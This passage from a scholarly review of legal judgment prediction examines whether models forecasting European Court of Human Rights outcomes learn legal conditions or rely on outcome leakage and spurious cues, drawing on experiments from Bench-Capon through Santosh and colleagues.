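The same model scores 50%, no better than chance, on a balanced test set in which the first five conditions always hold and only the sixth varies, because it predicts "eligible" every time.

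More generally, a model that ignores *k* of the six conditions has an accuracy of 1 − (2ᵏ − 1)/126 on the general set. Its accuracy is still 97.6% if it ignores two conditions and 94.4% if it ignores three. The gap is also hard to close in training, because only about 19 of 2,400 cases drawn this way would expose a model that ignores a single condition.

Bench-Capon made a similar calculation for his own data. A program that checked only whether the person is a spouse would identify 700 of the 1,200 ineligible cases. These are the 200 built to fail that condition and half of the other 1,000, which fail it by chance. A program that checked four conditions would identify 1,175. It would make 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases, an accuracy of almost 99%, which is very close to what the networks achieved.

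He checked this explanation on new cases in which every ineligible person failed exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. A network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored two would have scored 83% on this set, so the networks probably applied some of those four loosely.

Retraining on single-failure cases raised the scores of the networks with one and two hidden layers to about 98% on single-failure tests, while the network with three never got much above 80% in training. The retrained network whose results Bench-Capon plotted had the correct five-year difference between men and women, but both age thresholds were 15 years too low. Distance now mattered in the right direction for each type of patient, but the change came at about 40 miles instead of 50. On the original test, however, the retrained networks scored almost exactly the same as before, so nobody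 could have told from that score alone that they now used a much better rule. Bench-Capon concluded that "success is no guide as to the correctness of the rationale".

Looking inside a network did not solve the problem either. Bench-Capon trained one in reverse, from the outcome to the 64 facts, to find out which facts it associated with eligibility. It clearly associated eligibility with being a spouse and not being absent. But two of the noise variables ranked above gender, and distance and patient status did not make the top twelve, because each matters only in combination with the other. This is a reason for caution about the lists of influential topics in the 2016 study, since such a list can miss a fact whose effect depends on other facts and include one that has no effect.

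### The experiment repeated

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with current software and with training sets of 2,400 and 50,000 cases. They also turned Bench-Capon's check into a method. The method first measures a model's ordinary accuracy, then tests the model on sets that legal experts have built, one for each condition they care about. The researchers compare this to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time.

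Their age-and-gender set contains 40,000 cases that satisfy every other condition, so age and gender alone decide the result. In their patient-and-distance set, only the sixth condition decides the result. The table gives the accuracies of their networks with one hidden layer, averaged over 50 runs. An ineligible person may fail several conditions in the "mixed" data but fails exactly one in the "single-failure" data.

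| Training data | Mixed test | Single-failure test | Age and gender | Patient and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mixed | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 mixed | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

With 2,400 mixed cases, the networks were 99% accurate on the general test and near chance on both special sets. They scored 52.1% on the age and gender set, where a network that rejected everyone would have scored 57.5%, because only 42.5% of the people in that set are eligible.

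Training on about twenty times as many mixed cases raised general accuracy to 99.8%, but the networks still got more than a third of the special cases wrong. Changing which cases the networks trained on helped far more than adding cases of the same kind. Networks trained on 2,400 single-failure cases learned both conditions better than those trained on 50,000 mixed cases, though they scored almost four points lower on the general test. With 50,000 single-failure cases, the networks placed the age thresholds correctly, at 60 and 65.

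The networks also did well when Steging and colleagues simplified the problem by removing the noise and keeping only the conditions on age and distance. After training on mixed cases, they scored 99.7% on age and gender and 97.8% on patient and distance. Networks of this type can therefore represent both conditions. They had trouble with the full problem because they could fit most of its training data without learning these conditions.

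A further test used real law, the Dutch civil code's rules on when a person must repair damage caused to someone else. Ten yes-or-no facts determine the answer, which gives 1,024 possible cases, and the duty exists in 112 of them. One requirement is imputability, meaning that the act can be attributed to the person, for instance because they were at fault. Networks trained on 5,000 cases, which covered practically every combination, made almost no mistakes. Steging and colleagues note that a lookup table would do just as well with that coverage, so they also trained networks on 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the combinations.

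These networks scored 98% to 99% on the general test and 91% to 94% on a special test for imputability. A network that always found a duty would still score 87.5% on the second test, because the duty exists in 87.5% of its cases. When the act was not imputable, the average output of the networks with three hidden layers was 0.875 when it should have been 0. Steging and colleagues interpret this as the networks wrongly imposing a duty in 87.5% of these cases. Their accuracy figures imply a lower share, between about 45% and 70% depending on the network, which is still a poor result for a legal requirement.

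The general test could hardly have revealed the problem, because only 16 of the 912 combinations without a duty fail on imputability alone. A network that ignored imputability but made no other mistakes would score 99.1% on a test with equal numbers of each outcome. Among the 500 training cases, only about four would have shown that imputability matters.

How far this applies to Strasbourg depends on the Court's cases. Bench-Capon suggested that real claims might resemble his single-failure cases, since people seldom apply for a benefit when they fail every condition. The Court's filtering makes this resemblance more likely, because it removes most hopeless applications before judgment. But the grounds for a result can still overlap in the cases that remain. For example, if restrictions on expression that lack a legal basis are usually also unnecessary, a model could ignore the legal basis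 and lose very little accuracy.

### Three replies

A defender of prediction may say that Hart's distinction sets the wrong standard for a machine, because one can understand a rule without accepting it. Shapiro (2006), in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, supports this reading. He explains that the internal point of view is an attitude of acceptance that does not require moral approval, so a judge could have it and apply the law only to collect a salary. As a theorist, Hart described legal systems from outside while paying attention to how participants regard their rules. Shapiro contrasts this with a behaviourist observer, who records only how often people comply and what happens when they do not.

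This reply seems right, so the lack of a participant's attitude is not a good reason to deny that a model has learned some law. A model might represent the rule about pensionable age as a historian represents the rules of Roman law. But the reply does not show that the networks in these experiments learned the rule. They failed the much easier test of giving different answers for a child and a pensioner, which did not require them to accept the age condition.

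Another reply is that human judges may be no better. Pasquale and Cashwell acknowledge a long realist tradition that dismisses judges' stated reasons as cover for the real ones. They quote an assistant attorney general of Wisconsin who defended opaque sentencing algorithms by saying that a judge's head is "a black box, too". They answer that judges have to explain important decisions, and that people can question and rebuke judges who discriminate. A published reason is useful even if the judge thought of it after reaching the result. The Court in *Tergek* distinguished printouts from books, so a lawyer for the next prisoner can rely on that distinction or attack it.

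That is a good answer to someone who wants to replace written judgments with predictions alone, but it makes the critics' position harder to defend against a model that writes reasons. If a judge's reasons count because others can examine and contest them, then a model's reasons deserve examination on the same terms, even if they do not describe how the model reached its answer. A critic who insists that the reasons must have produced the decision may find that some judges fail that test too.

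The remaining reply is about scale. Steging and colleagues deliberately avoided natural language, and their largest network had only 37 hidden nodes. Age was one of 64 input numbers, and nothing marked it as more meaningful than the noise. A large language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, including text about pensions and courts, and a user can give it the six conditions in words. So it would be unreasonable to expect such a model to award a pensioner's benefit to a child just because a network from 1993 did.

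We can therefore learn little about current models from the failure rates, but the arithmetic applies to a model of any size. If most losing cases in a test set fail on several grounds, a model can score highly even if it has missed one or two of the conditions. To find out whether it has, researchers have to vary one condition at a time, which is much easier for some parts of human rights law than for others. They could take a case in which a restriction was lawful under Article 10, remove its basis in domestic law, and be confident that the answer should change to a violation. Proportionality has no fixed threshold like the 50-mile limit, so experts would first have to agree on how light the burden on the prison staff in *Tergek* would need to be before withholding the printouts became a violation.

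## Whether the facts given to models already reveal the outcome

Varying one condition at a time shows what a model has learned only if nothing else in the text reveals the outcome. Most models in this field receive the facts section of a judgment, which the Court finalises after deciding the case, so the text may well reveal it. Lawyer Monthly quotes Vasileios Lampos, a co-author of the 2016 study by Aletras and colleagues, as saying that the team would ideally have tested its method on applications to the Court but had no access to them. Other researchers have since looked for leakage, either by replacing the facts section with a document that predates the decision or by deleting phrases that reveal the outcome to see how far the score falls.

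### How a decision shapes the facts

Leakage can occur even if a court describes events accurately and without bias. Medvedeva and McBride explain that the facts of a case emerge during the litigation. Each side refines its account in response to the other, and witnesses may change theirs at a hearing. If the parties still disagree, the court has to decide what happened. It also considers only facts that matter under the rules it thinks are relevant. The published facts therefore follow the version of events the court accepted and omit much of what turned out not to matter.

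In *Tergek*, for example, the number of pages mattered because the Court thought checking each one would unreasonably burden prison staff. If the Court had found a violation because the prisoner needed the physiotherapy exercises, the drafter might have mentioned the 61 pages in passing and described his medical needs at length. Both versions would be accurate, but a model trained on thousands of judgments could learn that details about the burden on the authorities tend to go with "no violation". The pattern would be much weaker in a new complaint, because nobody has yet decided which details matter.

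Some leakage is more obvious. Watson and colleagues give the example of a judgment stating that a claim "succeeds", or, less directly, that a party "failed to establish" an allegation.

Training models on older cases and testing them on newer ones, as researchers often do, does not remove leakage of either sort. In *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) split 14,575 Strasbourg judgments by date to test how well models estimate the Court's awards for non-financial harm. They withheld every passage about compensation, and they describe the split as preventing temporal leakage. The split does prevent a model from learning from later judgments, but the input for each test case still includes a facts section that the Court finished after deciding that case. Raina and colleagues' test of GPT-5.4 also used facts sections finished after the decision, and they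 acknowledge that their model received the facts "as the Court sees them after hearing both parties".

### A correction to the 2016 data

The 2016 study also had a more basic problem. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) reports that the input still contained some of the Court's own arguments, which mentioned the outcome. This inflated the results. Three members of the team had corrected the problem in their own 2020 study, which left out the law section and covered nine Articles instead of three. Their support vector machine classified 75% of cases correctly on average, on balanced data where guessing would achieve 50%.

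On the three Articles from 2016, the corrected models averaged 77%, compared with 79% in the original study. The later study used more than three times as many cases for these Articles, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but most of the original accuracy remained without the Court's arguments. The input was still the Court's own account of the procedure and the facts, so the correction did not remove the subtler kind of leakage.

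The 2020 study also found that accuracy fell to between 58% and 68% on average when the models classified cases decided later than those they were trained on. The law and the complaints people bring change over time. A fair test for leakage therefore has to hold the dates constant and change only the document.

### The same cases before and after judgment

In 2021, Medvedeva and colleagues used application numbers to link each communicated case to the judgment or inadmissibility decision that followed it. They trained and tested every model twice on the same cases, once with the facts section and once with the communicated case. The models predicted whether the Court found a violation of at least one Article. For each test year, they trained the models on cases decided in earlier years, with equal numbers of each outcome.

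They compared three models: a support vector machine (SVM) that used runs of one to five words, a hierarchical BERT, and LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on legal texts. The table gives their macro-F1 scores.

| Test year | Cases | SVM, facts section | SVM, communicated case | Hierarchical BERT, facts section | Hierarchical BERT, communicated case | LEGAL-BERT, facts section | LEGAL-BERT, communicated case |
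|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 447 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 2017 | 503 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 2018 | 519 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 2019 | 540 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2020 | 509 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

From 2016 to 2019, every model scored 0.11 to 0.30 lower on communicated cases than on facts sections. In 2019, for example, hierarchical BERT's score fell from 0.92 to 0.64. It got about 43 of the 540 cases wrong using the facts sections and about 189 wrong using the communicated cases. Its accuracy on the communicated cases was 65%, seven points better than always predicting a violation.

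The neural models also lost their advantage over the SVM when they were given communicated cases instead of facts sections, which the Court had finished after its decision. Over those four years, hierarchical BERT averaged 0.85 on facts sections and the SVM 0.78, but on communicated cases they averaged 0.66 and 0.65. LEGAL-BERT did as well as hierarchical BERT on facts sections but worse than the SVM on communicated cases.

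In 2020, scores on facts sections fell sharply, while scores on communicated cases fell only slightly, so hierarchical BERT now did better on communicated cases. Medvedeva and colleagues found no explanation in the length of the cases, the vocabulary, the mix of respondent states, the number of cases or the Court's policies, and treated the year as an anomaly. Violations made up 67% of the 2020 cases, so always predicting a violation would have been more accurate than any of the models with either type of document.

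Nearly all of the drop came from violations that the models missed. Hierarchical BERT identified 93% of the violations from the facts sections in 2019 but only 38% in 2020, when it still identified 92% of the cases without a violation. If the complaints had changed this much, the forecasts should have got worse too. A change in the Court's drafting, or in how the software extracted the facts sections, seems more likely, though nobody has shown that either happened. In any case, a score that can fall from 0.92 to 0.56 in a year for no apparent legal reason is poor evidence that the model had learned what counts as a violation.

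### Leakage or missing information?

Medvedeva and colleagues conclude that the final ruling affects how the Court formulates the facts. They also recognise that a communicated case may be incomplete and one-sided because it summarises the applicant's complaint, whereas the facts section also considers the government's account. Watson and colleagues likewise point out that a lower score on pre-decision documents may mean that leakage has gone, that relevant information is missing, or both.

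The amount of text does not explain the gap. Facts sections averaged about 2,000 words and communicated cases about 1,800, so Medvedeva and colleagues cut words from the middle of each facts section until the lengths matched. The SVM then scored 0.83 for 2019 and 0.77 for 2018, compared with 0.79 and 0.78 on the full text. The two BERT models process only a limited number of words from either document, so the difference in length could not have helped them. But this check controls only for length, and a shortened facts section can still contain information that came from the government.

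The phrases the SVM relied on are more informative. The 100 n-grams with the largest weights averaged about 2.5 words for facts sections and 1.4 for communicated cases. The model for communicated cases relied mostly on single words and common pairs such as "public prosecutor" and "minor offences". Longer phrases that recur across many judgments are often stock formulas, so the difference is consistent with the models picking up drafting habits. It is not conclusive, because a long phrase can also describe a legally relevant event.

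Medvedeva and colleagues support their claim that communicated cases are one-sided by noting that the forecasting models predicted violations better than non-violations. In 2019, the SVM had an F1 of 0.73 for violations and 0.57 for non-violations. Part of this gap arises because F1 tends to be higher for the more common outcome, whatever the text contains. On the 2019 cases, a coin toss would score about 0.54 for violations and 0.46 for non-violations. The gap for hierarchical BERT, 0.67 against 0.61, is no larger than the gap for a coin toss. The evidence of one-sidedness is therefore clear for the SVM and LEGAL-BERT, but not for hierarchical BERT, whose performance fell the most.

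The missing-information explanation is also hard to reconcile with LEGAL-BERT's score of 0.90 in 2019, because the model can process only 512 tokens, perhaps a fifth of an average facts section. Medvedeva and colleagues themselves note that the opening paragraphs are generally about the procedure and the applicant, while the events behind the complaint tend to come later. If the government's evidence were responsible for the higher scores, a model should need the part of the text where that evidence appears.

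The models did better with the facts sections than with the communicated cases, even though only the communicated cases included the Court's questions to the government. These questions often show how the Court characterises the complaint in law.

The models may also have learned to tell two types of document apart. Medvedeva and colleagues counted cases that the Court had rejected on their substance as "no violation", and the facts for these presumably came from inadmissibility decisions instead of judgments. If the two types differ in layout or wording, for instance in paragraph numbering, a model could identify many non-violations without using the facts. This would not work on communicated cases, which all have the same format. It would still be leakage, because nobody knows before the decision which type of document the Court will issue, but it would not come from the selection of facts.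 *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) describes a new dataset that leaves out inadmissible cases, partly to make the results more reliable. Repeating the 2021 comparison on such a dataset would show how much of the gap comes from the type of document.

Much of the gap is probably leakage, but nobody can yet say how much. To measure it, researchers would need documents written before the decision that present both sides of the case. The government's written observations and the applicant's reply would be ideal, if the Court made them available.

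### Forecasts from earlier documents

*JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a public website that predicts the Court's decisions from communicated cases. Every month the system trains a new model on all its data except the latest month's, then predicts that month's decisions. When the paper was written, the database held 4,929 communicated cases with known results. To enlarge the training set, the system also used facts sections from the previous ten years for cases that had no communicated version. Training on these is legitimate as long as the test documents predate the decision. The site marks each sentence by whether the model associates it with the outcome the Court reached.

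The team reported an accuracy of 75% over two years, though their 2021 paper gives a figure of around 70%. They did not report how often the Court found a violation in those months. In the 2021 data for 2018 to 2020, the share of violations ranged from 58% to 67%, so an accuracy of 70% to 75% might be from a few points to about 17 points better than always predicting a violation.

Medvedeva and McBride surveyed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023 and found that only 12 (7%) used data suitable for predicting a decision. Seven of those 12 used text. Three more might have qualified, but their data were private. At least 27 of the 171 papers were about the Strasbourg Court, and one of these reported 98% accuracy on the Court's judgments.

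The 12 suitable papers covered nine courts and reported scores between 56% and 79%. Among those that used text, only JURI SAYS exceeded 70% accuracy. An American study based on plaintiffs' claims reached 67%, and another based on complaints reached 61%. The 79% came from a study of asylum decisions that added seemingly unrelated information, such as the weather and news trends. The courts and their mixes of outcomes differ, so comparing these scores with the 98% cannot measure leakage in the way the 2021 experiment did.

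More recent work has applied large language models to the same problem. Fernandes (2025), in *Forecasting the European Courts of Human Rights' Decisions*, a master's thesis, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on summaries of communicated cases. The best version achieved an accuracy of 73%, and for violations a recall of 81% and an F1 of 0.78. These figures allow a rough estimate of the baseline. The recall and F1 imply a precision of about 75%, so for every 100 violations in the test set, the model missed 19 and raised about 27 false alarms. If *v* is the share of violations, the errors add up to

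0.19*v* + 0.27*v* = 0.27

This gives a *v* of about 0.59, so always predicting a violation would have been right about 59% of the time. The model did about 14 points better. Among the 2021 study's forecasts for 2018 to 2020, the largest margin over the baseline was about nine points.

The thesis proposes using such a model to sort applications on arrival, but did not test this use. The Court communicates only about 15% to 20% of applications, after a first examination, so applicants do not have the communication document when they file. A model that works on the communicated cases may also not work on the rest.

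Language models also create a new source of leakage, because their training data may include the judgment. In early experiments, Raina and colleagues found that models had memorised cases, especially popular ones. If some of the thesis's test cases were in GPT-4o's training data, its score would partly reflect recall. Testing on decisions newer than the model avoids this problem. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5 and three competitors on every case argued on the merits before the US Supreme Court in the term beginning in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but conventional metrics overstated their performance.

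A much larger study of American civil courts bears on whether missing information explains weak forecasts. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) followed 102,721 cases through 835,190 filings and orders. At each filing, they estimated whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. They excluded the document that recorded the result and anything else filed that day or later, and compared each case only with cases resolved before it began. Their forecasts were right 61% of the time, whereas always predicting the most common outcome, a loss for the plaintiff, would have been right 44% of the time. Forecasts that gave a win or a loss a probability above 90% were right 95% to 97% of the time.

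Once Lera and colleagues accounted for case length, the forecasts did not become more certain as the record grew. If incomplete information were the main obstacle, the later filings should have helped, because both sides had presented their arguments by then. The cases were American civil suits, which often settle and are very different from complaints to Strasbourg, but the result still makes it less likely that adding the government's account to a communicated case would bring hierarchical BERT back to 0.92.

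### Deleting the phrases that reveal the result

Most courts do not publish anything like a communicated case. Researchers largely cannot access the claim and response forms of the UK Employment Tribunal, so Watson and colleagues instead tried to remove leakage from text drawn from the tribunal's judgments. They studied 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. To predict the outcome of each claim, a model received a description of a few words, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts averaging about 80 tokens. A language model had written both from the judgment, with instructions to leave the outcome out of the summary. The possible outcomes were a win, a loss or "other", which covers procedural orders.

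Watson and colleagues' main experiment used a linear model whose features were the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases. The language model DeepSeek flagged 200 of these phrases as likely to reveal the result. Watson and colleagues then trained a model on the flagged phrases alone, hid the phrases from the original model at test time, and trained a new model without them. They also gave the same summaries and descriptions to law PhD students who specialised in employment law. The macro-F1 scores below are out of 100.

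| Predictor | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Model with all phrases | 62.3 |
| Model with the 200 flagged phrases only | 56.1 |
| Original model, flagged phrases masked at test time | 60.9 |
| New model trained without the flagged phrases | 61.6 |
| Law PhD students | about 51 |

A model that always predicted a loss would score about 22, so the 200 phrases carry a lot of information. They were enough to outscore the students. Yet the original model's score fell only 1.4 points when it could not use them, and the retrained model's score fell less than one point. Because these drops are small, Watson and colleagues believe that "genuine legal signals" remain.

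They also treat the drop at test time as evidence that the original model relied on leakage. With 1,128 test claims, each score has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points. The comparisons use the same claims, which reduces the error in the differences, but a drop of 1.4 points is still weak evidence that the model depended on the flagged phrases. The individual claims provide better evidence. Annotators found signs of the outcome in about a quarter of the test claims, and all the trained models except one, which used only single words, scored higher on these than on the rest. This fits the finding from Strasbourg that the SVM relied on longer phrases when given facts sections.

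DeepSeek's list of flagged phrases is not very reliable. Watson and colleagues asked a law professor and a law PhD candidate to judge whether each of 30 phrases was leakage, without seeing DeepSeek's labels. The two agreed on 22 phrases. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 20 and with the professor on only 16. DeepSeek had flagged 20 of the 30 phrases, so a person who called every phrase leakage would also have agreed with it 20 times.

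Mistakes in the list affect the results in both directions. One of the flagged phrases that pointed most strongly to a win, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a common type of claim, about an employer withholding wages. A claimant can put those words on the form before the case is decided. If such claims often succeed, some of the 56.1 reflects the type of claim rather than leakage, and the experiment overstates how well the revealing phrases alone predict the outcome.

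But masking can still leave some leakage. Three-word phrases overlap, so after "claimant failed to" is deleted, a neighbouring phrase that shares two of its words may remain and reveal the outcome in the same way. More importantly, deleting phrases cannot undo the selection of facts. The language model wrote its summaries from judgments in which the tribunal had already decided whom to believe and what mattered. Without any telltale wording, a summary might report that an employer gave no warning before a dismissal, even though the parties had disputed this and the tribunal had sided with the claimant.

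The other scores in the study also suggest that much of what remains is statistical. DeepSeek scored 47 from the summaries with no examples and 54 with five, about as well as the students. The best trained models, which learned from 32,030 labelled claims, scored about 62. They could have learned how often each type of claim succeeds and which wording tends to accompany each result, information the students did not have. They could also have learned which facts the tribunal finds persuasive, which would be closer to law. The masking experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so it shows only that the models can predict outcomes without the flagged phrases, not that they use legally relevant facts instead.

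The tribunal percentages should not be applied to Strasbourg. The tribunal often has to decide who is telling the truth about a dismissal, and that finding may settle the claim, so its account of the facts can come very close to a verdict. In Strasbourg, national courts have usually established the facts already, so the facts sections should contain fewer phrases like "claimant failed to". But these sections are far longer than an 80-token summary and leave more room for selection and emphasis, which masking does not remove. The masking method would transfer well, and its results could be checked against Strasbourg's communicated cases. If masking removed most of the leakage, a model retrained on masked facts sections should lose much of its lead over one given communicated cases. If it still scored around 0.9, the masking probably missed whatever the model was using.

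## Whether models rely on wording with no legal bearing

Some wording predicts the outcome of a case without stating the result or having any legal bearing on it. The best-documented example is the word "represented", which comes from a stock sentence about the applicant's lawyer. Santosh and colleagues found that it was one of the strongest surface cues in a dataset of about 11,000 Strasbourg cases that Ilias Chalkidis and two colleagues published in 2019. Santosh's team, which included Oana Ichim, a specialist in the Court's case law, worked out how the cue had got into the data, trained models to ignore it, and checked whether those models then relied more on the passages a lawyer would pick out.

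### A stock sentence about the lawyer

Of the 7,100 training cases, 3,549 have the label "no violation", and the Court declared 2,608 of these inadmissible. An inadmissibility decision has a different layout from a judgment, so a model could learn to predict the label from the layout instead of the merits.

A judgment gives the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer in the procedure section, which the dataset leaves out. An inadmissibility decision usually gives the same details at the start of the facts, which the dataset includes. As a result, almost all the inadmissible cases open with the same formula, while the judgments do not. The paragraph numbers also differ, because the Court numbers paragraphs continuously and the procedure section of a judgment takes the first few numbers.

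| Training cases | Labelled "violation" | Labelled "no violation" |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 3,551 | 3,549 |
| Inadmissible cases | 0 | 2,608 |
| Cases containing "represented" | 17% | 68% |
| Average number of the first paragraph | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Average length in sentences | 55 | 35 |

A simple rule could predict "no violation" if the word "represented" appears and "violation" if it does not. On these figures, the rule would be right in 68% of the non-violation cases and 83% of the violation cases, or about three-quarters of the training set. But hiring a lawyer does not make it any less likely that a state has breached someone's rights.

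The length of the account of a complaint is also a cue, because the Court needs fewer facts to dismiss an inadmissible complaint than to decide an admissible one. Santosh and colleagues point out that no judge would reject a complaint because the account is short.

### How the models responded

Santosh and colleagues inserted the word "represented" into the facts of a case in which the court had found a violation, and this flipped their trained neural models' prediction. They do not say how often the insertion had this effect, so the example shows that the word could change a prediction but not how many predictions depended on it.

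Deleting only the paragraph numbers from the test cases cut the macro-F1 of the team's baseline, a hierarchical version of LEGAL-BERT, from 81.2 to 51.2 out of 100. A coin toss would have scored about 49, since about 66% of the test cases were violations. Part of the drop may have come from the model having rarely seen text without paragraph numbers. Some very short inadmissible cases had none, so the model could have learned to treat missing numbers as a sign of "no violation". Even so, a model that had learned to judge the events themselves should have scored much higher.

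The team then trained a new model on text without the numbers, and it scored 82.7, slightly more than the original. Removing a cue at test time shows whether a trained model relies on it, while retraining without the cue shows whether a model can do as well by other means. Watson and colleagues ran both tests on employment claims, and each lowered the score by less than two points. In the Strasbourg study, only removing the numbers at test time lowered the score, by 30 points.

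The retrained model may not have needed to learn any law, because the stock sentence about the lawyer was still in the text, and it indicates the type of document about as well as the numbers do. When two cues carry the same information, removing one need not reduce a model's accuracy.

Santosh and colleagues also compared the BERT models with decision trees, a much simpler kind of model that sorts cases by a series of questions. They limited the trees to three questions per case, each about a single word, such as whether it appears. The trees still scored almost as well as the BERT models. Three such questions cannot capture a legal argument, so a score only slightly higher is not evidence that BERT has captured one.

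### Finding the cues and hiding them

The decision trees were also the first step of the repair. The team trained a tree, noted the words it used, deleted those words from the data and trained another. Repeating this produced a list of predictive words. To drop words that were too rare to matter, they scored each word *t* for each outcome *y*:

LMI(*t*, *y*) = p(*t*, *y*) × log( p(*t* | *y*) / p(*t*) )

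The logarithm is large when a word is much more common in cases with that outcome than in cases generally. Multiplying by p(*t*, *y*), which measures how often the word and the outcome occur together, gives a low score to a word that appears in only a few cases.

Ichim then sorted the list, counting a word as legally relevant if a lawyer at the Court could use it on its own in legal reasoning. For the task of predicting any violation, she rejected "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". Most of these could appear in a short introduction of the applicant and each side's representatives. Sorting the words took her far less time than marking up hundreds of cases would have.

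Ichim's choices are harder to accept for some of the other tasks. For predicting which Articles the Court found violated, the words she rejected include "arrested", "detained" and "investigation". Article 5 protects liberty, so one of the first things a court needs to know is whether the authorities detained someone. "Detained" does not settle whether the detention was lawful, which may be why Ichim rejected it, but it refers to a legally relevant fact. She also rejected "religious" because she considered "freedom" the legally important word in "religious freedom". Testing words one at a time can therefore exclude a word that matters only in combination with others, much as Bench-Capon's ranking of facts missed distance and patient status.

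The second step was adversarial training, which sets parts of a network against each other. A feature extractor F turns the text *x* into a list of numbers, and a classifier C uses these to predict the outcome *y*. The team added further networks, called discriminators, which try to work out the cues from the same numbers. One predicts the respondent state, one the length of the text, and one which of the rejected words appear. The discriminator D*ₖ* for cue *k* learns to minimise its own error:

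L( D*ₖ*(F(*x*)), *yₖ* )

Here *yₖ* is the true value of the cue, such as the name of the state, and the loss L measures how wrong a prediction is. Meanwhile, the feature extractor and the classifier learn to minimise

L( C(F(*x*)), *y* ) − Σ*ₖ* λ*ₖ* L( D*ₖ*(F(*x*)), *yₖ* )

The first term is the error in predicting the outcome, so minimising it favours features that help to predict violations. The second term subtracts the discriminators' errors, so the total falls as those errors grow. This favours features that don't let the discriminators recover the cues. The weight λ*ₖ* sets how much accuracy the training may give up to hide cue *k*.

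Gradient reversal lets all the parts train at the same time. Training normally works backwards through the network from an error and computes the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce that error. The team placed an extra layer between the feature extractor and each discriminator. This layer passes the features forward unchanged, but on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ. The discriminator's weights therefore change to detect the cue better, while the feature extractor's weights change to make the cue harder to detect.

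This hides a cue only from the discriminators, which were small networks. The features may still contain the cue in a form that the classifier can use.

### Accuracy and expert agreement after the repair

Santosh and colleagues measured how closely the text that most influenced each model's predictions matched the passages that legal experts had marked as relevant. They used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributed to a prediction by tracking how the output changes as the input moves gradually from a blank to the real text. They combined the token scores into a score for each paragraph, adjusted for its length. If an expert had marked *k* paragraphs in a case, they took the *k* paragraphs with the highest scores and calculated the share that the expert had also marked.

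The table gives results for two of their tasks. Every model below the baseline in the table trained on text without paragraph numbers.

| Model | Any violation: macro-F1 | Any violation: expert agreement | Violated Articles: macro-F1 | Violated Articles: expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of paragraphs | – | 28.2% | – | 36.7% |
| Baseline | 81.2 | 29.7% | 58.8 | 40.1% |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 82.7 | 31.5% | 58.4 | 41.9% |
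| State also hidden | 81.2 | 33.4% | 56.4 | 43.6% |
| Length also hidden | 82.0 | 33.6% | 58.9 | 43.1% |
| Rejected words also hidden | 82.0 | 33.8% | 58.5 | 44.5% |
| All of these hidden | 81.5 | 34.5% | 58.1 | 46.0% |

Hiding the cues reduced accuracy very little and raised agreement with the experts on every task. When predicting which Articles were violated, the fully repaired model reached 46% agreement, compared with 37% for paragraphs chosen at random. If an expert marked ten paragraphs, the model's top ten would typically include four or five of them, and a random ten would include three or four. The baseline's agreement was only about three points above chance, even though its predictions were just as accurate.

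These gains come from small samples, with 25 test cases for the first task and 50 for the second, and each agreement figure has a standard error of about three points. Comparing models on the same cases gives more certainty. On both tasks in the table, the difference between hiding everything and only removing the paragraph numbers was statistically significant. The difference was not significant (p = 0.07) on the task closest to the judges' position, where the model also received the list of Articles the applicant had invoked.

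The choice of expert markings also matters. For the first task, Ichim both chose the words to hide and marked the passages, so the test was not independent of the repair. The markings for the second task came from a separate 2021 dataset, which avoids this problem, but they were made to show which paragraphs supported an allegation. A model could agree with them by finding what the complaint was about, without identifying what made it succeed.

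Ichim also rated highlighted texts from 40 cases without knowing which model had produced each one. On a scale from −2 to 2, her average rating for whether the highlighted words were enough to reach the prediction rose from 0.15 to 0.55 after the full repair. Her rating for avoiding irrelevant words rose from 0.48 to 0.63. The repaired model spread its attention over longer stretches of text, while the model without the extra hiding focused on isolated words and the beginnings of sentences. The team suspected that the latter was counting sentences to estimate the length of the case.

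### How many non-violations were real

The repair was incomplete because the team kept the original labels. The model for the first task still had to separate violations from a mixture of real non-violations and inadmissible cases.

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) checked these labels against the Court's published conclusions, using filters that a legal expert helped design.

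| Part of the 2019 dataset | Recorded non-violations | Wholly or partly inadmissible | Real non-violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,549 | 2,636 | 652 |
| Development | 690 | 530 | 109 |
| Test | 1,024 | 636 | 382 |

Fewer than one in five of the cases recorded as non-violations in the training set were actually non-violations. The rows do not add up because the dataset contained other errors. In some cases, the Court had found a violation, but its conclusion did not match the keywords the compilers had searched for. For example, a conclusion might mention only an award of compensation, which the Court makes only after finding a violation.

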